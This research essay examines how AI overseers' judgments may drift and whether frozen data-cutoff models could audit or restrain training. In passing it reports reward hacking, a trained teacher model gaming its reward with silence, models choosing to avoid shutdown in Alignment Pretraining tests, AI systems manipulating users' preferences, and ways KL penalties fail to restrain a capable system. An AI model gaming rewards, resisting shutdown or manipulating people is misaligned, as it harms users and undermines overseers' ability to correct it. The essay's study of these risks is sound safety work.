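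For this reason, exam scoring organisations commonly mix expert-scored answers in with the ordinary ones without telling raters which are which. They may retrain or dismiss raters who fall below a set level of agreement, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*. A company should also hide its test items, but it should be wary of retraining overseers, because those who have learned the expected verdicts can no longer show whether their own have changed. Whether the old verdicts deserve that much authority is a separate question.

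The old cases are also easier than today's work. Anthropic's comparisons cover chat replies, while overseers now also check long pieces of work by AI agents. An overseer might judge a chat reply exactly as people did in 2022 and still have become far more willing to approve an agent's work without reading it.

A data-cutoff model could supply the missing verdicts on new cases, but existing models are too weak. Levine and colleagues had models trained on pre-1931 text try each of a set of programming exercises 100 times. The only correct programs were single lines or small changes to examples in the prompt. A model with a 2021 cutoff would have read code, but at its present size it couldn't judge a large program.

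A capable modern model could work out what workplace guidelines from 2021 imply for an AI agent that reads staff messages, but the guidelines don't fully answer that question, so the model would also draw on what it learned from later text. Using the same stored version of the model in every audit would help. Its bias would then affect the first and last audits about equally, so a growing gap between its interpretation and the overseers' would still suggest that the overseers had changed, even if the size of the gap in any one audit meant little.

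### A penalty for moving away from human text

An audit only detects drift, but developers could also use a frozen reference during training to limit what a system learns from overseers who have drifted. In reinforcement learning, the system produces answers, a reward model trained on overseers' judgments scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The system may learn to exploit errors in the scores (reward hacking), and it will also learn whatever the overseers have come to accept.

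Developers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. In the standard form, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, training maximises

$$r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $r$ is the average reward, $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the system gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and large if the system often gives answers the reference would almost never give.

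The reference is usually the same model at an earlier stage of training. A data-cutoff model could take its place, since it gives a low probability to kinds of text that hardly anyone wrote before AI. If overseers in 2027 began to reward a type of excuse that nobody used in 2021, the penalty for departing from the reference would discourage the model from using it. OpenAI came close to this with InstructGPT by penalising departures from a version of GPT-3, whose training text was older than ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have tried a data-cutoff model as the reference for this purpose since then.

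Such a penalty would do little to help Ruth. "I missed you terribly" is an ordinary sentence in letters and novels, so a model of human text gives it a fair probability. In a letter it was usually true, but the penalty depends only on how likely the words are.

Even unlikely acts are cheap. Suppose the reference gives some act a probability of 1%, and training raises it to 50%. The divergence is

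$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 1.6\text{ nats}.$$

If this choice comes up once in a text of 1,000 tokens and nothing else changes, the penalty averages 0.0016 nats per token. A developer who watches only the per-token average would hardly notice it.

The best possible system under this penalty has a simple form, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives. With $\beta$ written out, it is

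$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If the act earns one extra point of reward and $\beta$ is 0.2, its odds rise by a factor of $e^5\approx148$, which raises its probability from 1% to 60%. Keeping that probability at 2% would require a $\beta$ of about 1.4. But then the odds of a good habit worth one point could also only double, so training would achieve very little.

### Why a good imitator may still be a poor restraint

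Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the penalty becomes unreliable when a capable system encounters a new situation. This is partly because training on human text makes the reference assign a decent probability to what people do, but doesn't ensure that it assigns a tiny probability to everything they would never do. If people never commit some act and the reference gives it a 1% probability, a system that commits it 1% of the time incurs no penalty.

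Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns a weight to every computable rule that could have produced the recorded behaviour, with more weight for shorter rules. One rule might be "act as these people do", and another might be "act as these people do until a robot wins an election, then get as much reward as possible by any means". Both fit the record equally well until a robot wins an election, so the longer rule has less weight only because of its length. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to write, the longer rule has about a millionth ($2^{-20}$) of the shorter rule's weight. After the election, a system could follow the extra clause for any length of time with a total penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats.

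More data helps only extremely slowly, because there is always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. The problem is worse for a frozen reference, since everything new after its cutoff is unprecedented to it. A model with a 2021 cutoff has no record of how people supervise hundreds of AI agents at once, so its probabilities would be least reliable in the situations where developers most need a restraint.

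Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a language model played the teacher in a chat and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral, an open base model, wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference. They fixed the total divergence allowed for a whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and because an empty reply counts as neutral, the teacher earned half the maximum reward every time. With 10 nats, the teacher partly learned to do this. An AI judge preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat version in 89%.

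A divergence of ten nats is enough to turn something that the reference does once in 22,000 conversations ($e^{10}\approx22{,}000$) into a certainty. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the trained system had probably moved further from people than from the model of people. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once a transcript contains several empty lines, the reference predicts more of them, and further silence adds almost no divergence. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations, although the divergence per token was lower.

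The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the researchers didn't show that the most rewarding behaviour is simple in general. Also, nobody can build the theorem's ideal imitator.

They suggest a more cautious reference, which gives each act the lowest probability that any plausible rule gives it. If three plausible rules give silence 1%, 0.1% and zero, its probability is zero and no finite penalty allows it. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system stops and asks a person for help. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute such a reference. If the reference is frozen, the system also can't ask the people of 2021. The question would go to today's overseers, whose possible drift was the reason for having the reference.

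### Other work on the penalty

No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a test of four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 on a Llama model trained to satisfy an AI judge. Reward hacking was similar at every weight, according to a stronger judge.

How much this matters depends on the errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if very large errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty can still bring real improvement. If such errors are more common (heavy-tailed, in statistical terms), a system can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference. Very large errors seemed to be rare enough in the reward models they measured, though they warn that this may not hold for future ones.

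A chi-squared penalty, $\sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-1$, grows much faster than a KL penalty when a system makes rare acts more common. Raising an act's probability from 20% to 50% gives a penalty of 0.22 under KL and 0.56 under chi-squared, while raising it from 1% to 50% gives 1.6 under KL and 24 under chi-squared. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the chi-squared penalty to both how often a system ends up in each situation and what it does there, and proves that this can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. But the guarantee requires a reference that already behaves fairly well in the situations that matter, and a model of old text has little or no relevant behaviour in new ones.

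*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that steering training towards solutions where the reward is more accurate works better than a KL penalty. It also finds that it helps to reset the reference from time to time by replacing it with the current version of the system. This is the opposite of freezing the reference, because each reset moves the standard along with the system.

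A small model with an early cutoff would be a particularly crude reference. Levine and colleagues found that talkie assigns lower probability to text about events after its cutoff. If a modern subject added only 0.1 bits per byte, a 1,000-byte answer would incur an extra penalty of about 69 nats, far more than the 1.6 nats for a bad choice. The system could lower its penalty most easily by writing vaguely in old-fashioned words. Developers usually compute the penalty token by token, so the two models would also have to split text into tokens the same way.

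A modern model told to write like people of 2021 would avoid these difficulties, but it would hardly penalise AI habits, because it has trained on a great deal of AI text and gives those habits a fair probability.

### Predicting people in a world without advanced AI

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, propose using a powerful language model only to predict documents. To get good AI safety research, someone would write an opening that makes an excellent human paper the likely continuation, then read what the model predicts. The same method could produce the report of a panel that spent a year discussing Ruth's companion, with no AI to consult. This would do much more than look up what people thought in 2021, because the predicted people could consider new questions.

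But an accurate predictor of recent text will sometimes predict AI text. When Hubinger and colleagues had a GPT-3.5 model write a short article about the future of AI, it ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." The model had been through post-training, which may have encouraged it to say so. Asking for unusually good work increases the risk that a model will predict AI text. For example, a superb game of chess would have come from two very strong human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022.

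Suppose, with invented rates of quality, that one human page in a million contains a brilliant argument, and one AI page in a thousand does. Before ChatGPT, perhaps one web page in 10,000 contained AI text, which is about what Visokay and colleagues' detector flagged in old crawls. The probability that a brilliant page came from an AI would then have been

$$\frac{0.0001\times0.001}{0.0001\times0.001+0.9999\times0.000001}\approx 9\%.$$

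If AI writes a quarter of pages, the same calculation gives 99.7%. A predictor trained on recent text would be right to continue such a page the way an AI would.

Hubinger and colleagues mainly fear that the predicted author could be a hostile AI. If someone asks for a full solution to a problem that people are very unlikely to solve soon, the most likely author of such a document may be a superhuman AI trying to manipulate its readers. The predictor's guess at such a text could be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superhuman.

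One remedy is to have the prompt describe a world with less AI, for example through news reports that a disaster has destroyed computer chip factories. But a sufficiently capable AI could have faked any such report, so the prompt can't push the probability of a hostile author below the probability the model already assigns to such an AI existing. An earlier cutoff lowers that second probability, because the training text comes from a time when powerful AI was much less likely. It also makes it harder for a prediction to fulfil itself, because text written today can't affect what happened in 2021.

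The researchers acknowledge that several problems remain. A model trained only on old data has less to learn from. One trained on everything and then asked about an alternative 2020 has read what actually happened that year, so it may treat the prompt as fiction or as a sign of manipulation. Even a model with an early cutoff might infer from its own existence that powerful AI was coming. Removing AI text from recent data would keep more of the data, but if even a little gets through, the model learns that AI text occurs. A hostile AI could also persuade people to write what it wants, the most extreme form of spillover. Finally, no cutoff makes it safe to ask for something no conceivable group of people could produce, because only an AI could then be the author.

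Nobody has tried the full proposal with a data-cutoff model. The nearest experiment in alignment research removed text about AI, not text written by AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them scenarios in which an AI assistant chooses between a safe action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on text filtered to remove discussion of AI chose it 31% of the time. Adding made-up documents about well-behaved AI to unfiltered training text lowered the share to 9%. The three models ranked in the same order on questions that none of those documents covered.

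An early cutoff would probably act like a weak version of the filter. It would remove recent reports of misbehaving AI, but a 2021 cutoff would still leave in text about HAL 9000, the murderous computer from a 1968 film, and the filter was designed to catch such text. The more effective method adds documents written by current AI models, so a frozen reference can't use it.

Researchers in other fields already choose older models to avoid AI text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's base model davinci-002 as relatively clean, since newer base models may have trained on other models' output. Models like davinci-002 can imitate a style, but neither they nor the newer data-cutoff models could work through a year of research or run a convincing panel on Ruth's companion. They would predict what a report from that work looks like, probably with weak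 arguments.

Training a strong data-cutoff model might cost upwards of $200 million, based on AI researcher Owain Evans's estimate for a leading model. His *Vintage Large Language Models* suggests training a model on text up to 2021 and then making two copies. One would keep training on the same old text, while the other would train on newer material and become an ordinary product. The two models would share most of the cost.

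Evans also suggests that a data-cutoff model could delegate some of its work to a stronger current model, as long as no later information comes back. Yakura and colleagues similarly require the cutoff in their experiments to hold for the whole system that people use, including any tools. This condition seems manageable when the delegated task is arithmetic or checking whether a program runs. But if the current model had to explain what was wrong with the companion's answer to Ruth, the explanation it sent back would draw on writing about AI companions since 2022.

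## Should earlier judgment have authority over later judgment?

Suppose an audit with old cases raises an alarm, and the company rules out new staff and new instructions as the cause. Its overseers now approve of something that people in 2021 condemned. The audit can measure how far their judgment has moved, but not whether it has improved. By the 1970s, nearly all American doctors had come to prefer telling patients about a cancer diagnosis. An audit based on doctors' 1961 standards would have raised an alarm, though few people today would want it to have stopped the change.

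An old verdict can be evidence of what people thought without having authority over what they should think now. Göttlich and colleagues use old judgments as evidence in their Ranke-4B models, which are meant to reproduce the normative judgments of years such as 1913 and 1933. They leave the prejudices of those years in because researchers need to study them. They plan a "responsible access framework" for the sensitive material, according to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev. A historian who questions the 1933 model about race wants to know how people argued for such views, not whether to adopt them. Using a frozen reference to correct overseers would go further and give past judgments authority over present ones.

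### Advice for Archimedes

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published a thought experiment that makes deferring to the past look unattractive. In *Archimedes's Chronophone*, the Greek mathematician Archimedes has built a telephone that reaches the twenty-first century. We would like to help his society, for example by turning it against slavery centuries early. But the device transmits the way of thinking behind our words instead of the words themselves, and Archimedes hears what that way of thinking produces in his own culture.

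1. A caller says that women should have the vote. The caller has looked up what modern culture considers wise government, so Archimedes hears what his own culture recommends, which is to install a virtuous tyrant.
2. The caller tries a careful philosophical argument for equality before the law. Archimedes hears an equally careful argument that wealthy male landowners deserve special privileges, because the caller was looking for reasons to believe what the caller's own era already believed.
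3. The caller recommends the scientific method. Out comes a passage from Plato against learning through the senses.
4. The caller describes a real doubt about whether science, as people practise it, finds the truth. Archimedes hears a real doubt about deference to authority. If the caller only pretends to doubt, he hears an argument for deference.

The first person to turn against slavery can't have begun by looking for arguments against it, since anyone who looks for them has already turned against it. A society can therefore correct an error it hasn't noticed only through ways of thinking that don't require knowing the conclusion in advance. In a follow-up, *Chronophone Motivations*, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted readers to look for such ways of thinking and use them today.

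Yudkowsky didn't discuss frozen references, but we can use the device to test one. "Let the judgments of five years ago decide" would reach Archimedes as much the same advice, and following it would preserve slavery, because the Syracusans of five years earlier kept slaves. "Compare your judgments with those of five years ago and explain the differences" would do less harm. The comparison wouldn't reveal that slavery was wrong, because both sets of judgments supported it, but it wouldn't forbid abolition either.

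One reader objected that nobody can say what the chronophone would transmit, because modern and ancient ideas don't match up in any unique way. That is a fair complaint about the device, but we can still ask whether we would want an earlier society to have followed a rule we propose for ourselves. The answer depends on the society. Deferring to earlier judgment looks bad in Archimedes's case because we think morals have improved since his time, but deferring to the judgments of 1928 would have been good advice for Germans in 1938.

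### Following moral change instead of stopping it

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to build AI systems that learn from how moral views change over time. They worry that training on today's preferences will make today's moral blind spots permanent. Training on preferences from 2021 would have the same problem.

They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, almost all of it in English. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they trained one model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion to stand in for the people of the time. They built all 18 models from Meta's Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text. Even the thirteenth-century versions therefore began with modern knowledge and values, so none of the 18 is a data-cutoff model.

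To describe a model's values, the researchers asked it 5,104 questions and condensed the answers into 19 numbers, such as how readily it favors one moral rule over another when they conflict. They compared two models by the cosine similarity of their 19 numbers. They then had an AI system learn from the preferences of each century's model, one century at a time, and gave it three tasks.

- In Follow, it has to stay close to the values of the current century.
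- In Predict, it has to come close to the values of later centuries, whose preferences it hasn't seen.
- In Coevolve, the researchers also train the simulated people on the AI's answers, so that influence runs both ways. They then check how close the people's values come to those of the later centuries.

The simplest method retrained the system on each century's preferences. Two others forecast preferences by extending the past trend, then trained the system on the forecast. These are the scores with direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference labels without a separate reward model. Higher is better, but scores aren't comparable across columns.

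| Method | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on current preferences | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Forecast one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Forecast two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Forecasting did slightly worse than retraining on Predict, the task designed for forecasting, and helped only in Coevolve. With reinforcement learning, the longer forecast beat retraining on Predict by 29.5 to 23.3, but both scores were lower than any in the table's Predict column. In Coevolve, combining forecasting with reinforcement learning left the system unable to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and concede that their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

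Their scoring of progress is a more basic problem. For each century, they find the system's closest match among that century and all later ones, then add up these matches. A system that resembles only the third century in the series gets full credit for three centuries, while one that resembles the ninth gets it for all nine. This treats later values as better than earlier ones, which is the reverse of the assumption behind deference, although the researchers call it neutral because they don't specify in advance which way morals should move. If AI had corrupted people's values by 2100, a system that anticipated the corruption would score very well.

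### How a loop can lock beliefs in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people and AI systems learn from each other. It defines "lock-in" as a state in which one set of beliefs dominates and alternatives have almost vanished. Its mathematical model has $N-1$ people and one AI, all trying to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone takes a noisy measurement. The people tell the AI their beliefs and how confident they are, and the AI combines these reports and sends back the result.

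The trouble is that people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence when it partly consists of what they told it, so they count their own opinions twice. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each person and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI, where 1 means as much as their own evidence. One trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

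With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, this factor is 4. Confidence from the first few rounds quadruples with every trip, while new measurements add only a steady amount, so early chance errors outweigh everything people learn later. Whenever the factor exceeds 1, the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. In simulations with a factor of 1.1, all 15 runs ended this way, while at 0.9 the estimates approached the truth.

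The main argument for a frozen reference is that it takes no input from this loop. But the same equations suggest that it wouldn't help much if people treated it as just one more opinion. If they began to consult it after the loop had been running for some time, its fixed weight would soon be negligible beside confidence that keeps quadrupling. For the reference to have a lasting effect, people would have to trust the AI less or keep the comparison separate from their ordinary judgments.

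The model assumes that a correct answer exists, which is debatable for moral questions, and that nobody notices the double counting. In practice, people check facts, and AI systems also learn from sources other than their users.

The evidence that such a loop already operates is suggestive at best. Qiu and colleagues studied about 838,000 conversations people had with OpenAI's models over a year. In messages about morality, politics or religion, the range of ideas narrowed over time among users of GPT-4 but widened among users of GPT-3.5. The trend did turn downwards at each of the three model updates they could examine. When they analysed the most active users individually, all six measures of diversity pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They don't know what caused the declines.

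### Why approval after the fact proves little

People inside such a loop can't settle the matter by saying they are happy with their new views. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would at first rate this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he sincerely rates each further exposure at +100. The sum of his ratings is then −100 after one step, zero after two and positive from the third on, so a system that maximises this sum has an incentive to convert him if the interaction lasts at least three steps. If only his final opinion counts, the system has that incentive even when there is a single step.

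Bob's approval is weak evidence that the system taught him something, because he would probably have approved even if it had misled him. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of people who learn something from an AI endorse the change in their views, and 85% of people it misleads do the same. An endorsement then multiplies the odds that someone learned something by only $0.90/0.85\approx1.06$. Bob's views from before he encountered the system were at least not shaped by it.

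But Bob's earlier disapproval is weak evidence too. People who haven't yet changed their minds will usually object to the new view, whether or not it is an improvement. Carroll and colleagues also show how a system can do harm by serving someone's original preferences. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him believing in them and draw him back in if he stops. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life, so a system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him miserable.

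Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One rule uses the preferences people would have had without the AI. This would be a better standard than a frozen reference because it allows for ordinary moral change, but nobody can observe those preferences. Another rule permits only actions that every version of the person would prefer to the system doing nothing, which in Bob's case means the system does nothing. A company that required the people of 2021 and the people of 2027 to agree could act on hardly any question where opinion had changed.

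Earlier judgment is worth consulting because AI did not influence it, but that is a poor reason to give it authority over later judgment. Older influences such as advertising still shaped it.

### What people would want on reflection

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a standard that starts from people at one time but is not bound by their views at that time. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A follows his instruction but does not give him what he wants.

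Yudkowsky imagined a very powerful AI that would extend this idea to everyone alive. It would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were closer to the people they wish to be. It would act on these wishes where they agree and leave matters open where they diverge.

When a reader asked whether this meant extending trends in the values of current and historical people, Yudkowsky replied that he meant a detailed model of each person's mind. This is an important difference from *ProgressGym*, because a trend can lead to values that nobody would accept on reflection, whereas the case for giving Fred box B rests on something Fred already cares about.

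Yudkowsky also considered whether people should inspect the result before letting the AI act on it. He asked, "should the past have a veto over the future?" and imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, which nearly all Americans now accept. He left open the possibility of a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and could only accept or reject it.

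If everyone's reflection led to the same conclusions, it wouldn't matter whether the process started from the people of 2021 or of 2027. The choice would matter if AI had changed how people reflect, for example whose advice they trust or what sort of person they hope to become, because the process takes these things from the people it starts with. Someone who has come to rely on a companion like Ruth's might want its opinions to count as knowledge.

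Starting the extrapolation from an earlier date would avoid this, but it would exclude anyone born since then and whatever people have rightly learned. Nobody can model the minds of the people of 2021, and an archive is a poor substitute. The text that survives from 1850, for example, contains very little of what enslaved people thought, while extrapolation from everyone alive then would have included their wishes. Even if somebody could carry out the procedure, Yudkowsky didn't think anyone would be obliged to change their opinion to match the result.

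### Asking for reasons

A more practical position is that people must explain a gap between earlier and later judgment, but the gap doesn't decide who is right. In Ruth's case, the overseers who accept the comforting lie would have to say how it differs from salespeople befriending lonely pensioners. They might answer that Ruth knows she is talking to a program and has asked it to play along. Others can check whether that is true and argue about whether it matters. Saying only that such lies are normal now would describe the drift without justifying it.

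They might also reject the comparison with salespeople, and reasonably so, since a present-day researcher made it. *Chronologic* cites the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who argued that understanding the past requires a "fusion of horizons", in which two worlds meet and reflect on their differences, rather than a reconstruction of the past in pure form. Underwood's team concludes that historical models will have to give up some of their purity before they can talk to us, and suspects that the first convincing ones will reflect on what they know rather than be kept ignorant of later history. If this is right, a company that claims to obey the judgment of 2021 on a new case is partly obeying whoever interprets that judgment. Asking for reasons makes the interpretation explicit.

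The weakness of this position is that reasons are easy to produce. An AI assistant can defend either side of Ruth's case in seconds, and colleagues whose views have drifted in the same direction may well find its defence convincing. Like the chronophone's second message, such a defence is an argument built backwards from a conclusion. It would help if overseers recorded what changed their minds when it happened, and if unexposed people judged the explanations.

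Also, only people who have changed their minds have to give reasons, so an error shared by the 2021 and 2027 verdicts goes unnoticed. A company could reduce this bias by asking for reasons for a random sample of unchanged verdicts too.

It still needs a rule for what to do while the argument continues. If the old verdict stands until someone refutes it, earlier judgment in effect regains its veto. If the new one stands, training will pass it on to the next system before anyone has examined it. For most cases, the best compromise is probably to leave the disputed labels out of training for now. This isn't neutral, because the system must still give Ruth some answer, but it avoids strengthening either view.

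### Telling persuasion from learning

The argument would be easier to settle if a test could show whether people had learned something or merely been talked into it. Their ratings alone can't show this. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same ratings can make the AI's influence look welcome. If the system had coaxed Bob into exercise, which he hated at first and then came to love, his ratings could be identical. A test that doesn't assume the answer therefore has to examine how the change came about.

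One candidate comes from probability theory. If you expect to be more confident of something tomorrow, you already have a reason to be more confident today. For a rational person, the expected later belief $b_1$ should therefore equal the present belief $b_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}[b_1\mid b_0]=b_0.$$

Over many questions, people's starting opinions should then not predict which way those opinions will change. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this test to language models as they reason about forecasts, Reddit debates and reviews of scientific papers. It reports that models from all the main families tended to become more confident in their initial positions, and that this tendency was associated with less accurate forecasts. The test can be run without knowing the correct answers, which makes it attractive for moral questions.

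Researchers could try the same with overseers by asking, before and after they consult an assistant, how confident they are that various acts are acceptable. Suppose that answers which started at 70% average 80% afterwards, and those that started at 30% average 20%. A line through the changes has a slope of

$$\frac{10-(-10)}{70-30}=0.5,$$

where learning should give a slope of about zero. The test needs many unrelated questions, because a single new fact can rightly move everyone in the same direction. Careless first answers would also pull the slope down and could hide real entrenchment. And if an assistant raised everyone's confidence by the same ten points, the slope would be zero.

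To detect that last case, researchers could run a second test in which they randomly assign the assistant to argue for or against the comforting lie. If approval rises by 12 points when the assistant argues for the lie and falls by 12 when it argues against, people are adopting whichever view it argues for. A rise of 12 and a fall of only 2 would suggest that the case for the lie is stronger, although the assistant may just be better at arguing for that side.

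It would also help if overseers who have changed their minds explained their reasons, in their own words and without the assistant, to people who have never used AI. If the reasons persuade these listeners too, the assistant's fluency and the overseers' trust in it can't fully explain the change. But false rumours also spread from person to person, so the listeners' agreement is only moderately good evidence of learning.

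Finally, overseers could write down in advance what would change their minds. Someone who condemns the companion's lie might write that they would accept it if lonely people who are told such lies are no lonelier a year later. If they come to accept it after months of using an assistant, without any such finding, somebody should ask why. They may have met a good argument they hadn't foreseen, but then they should be able to say what it was.
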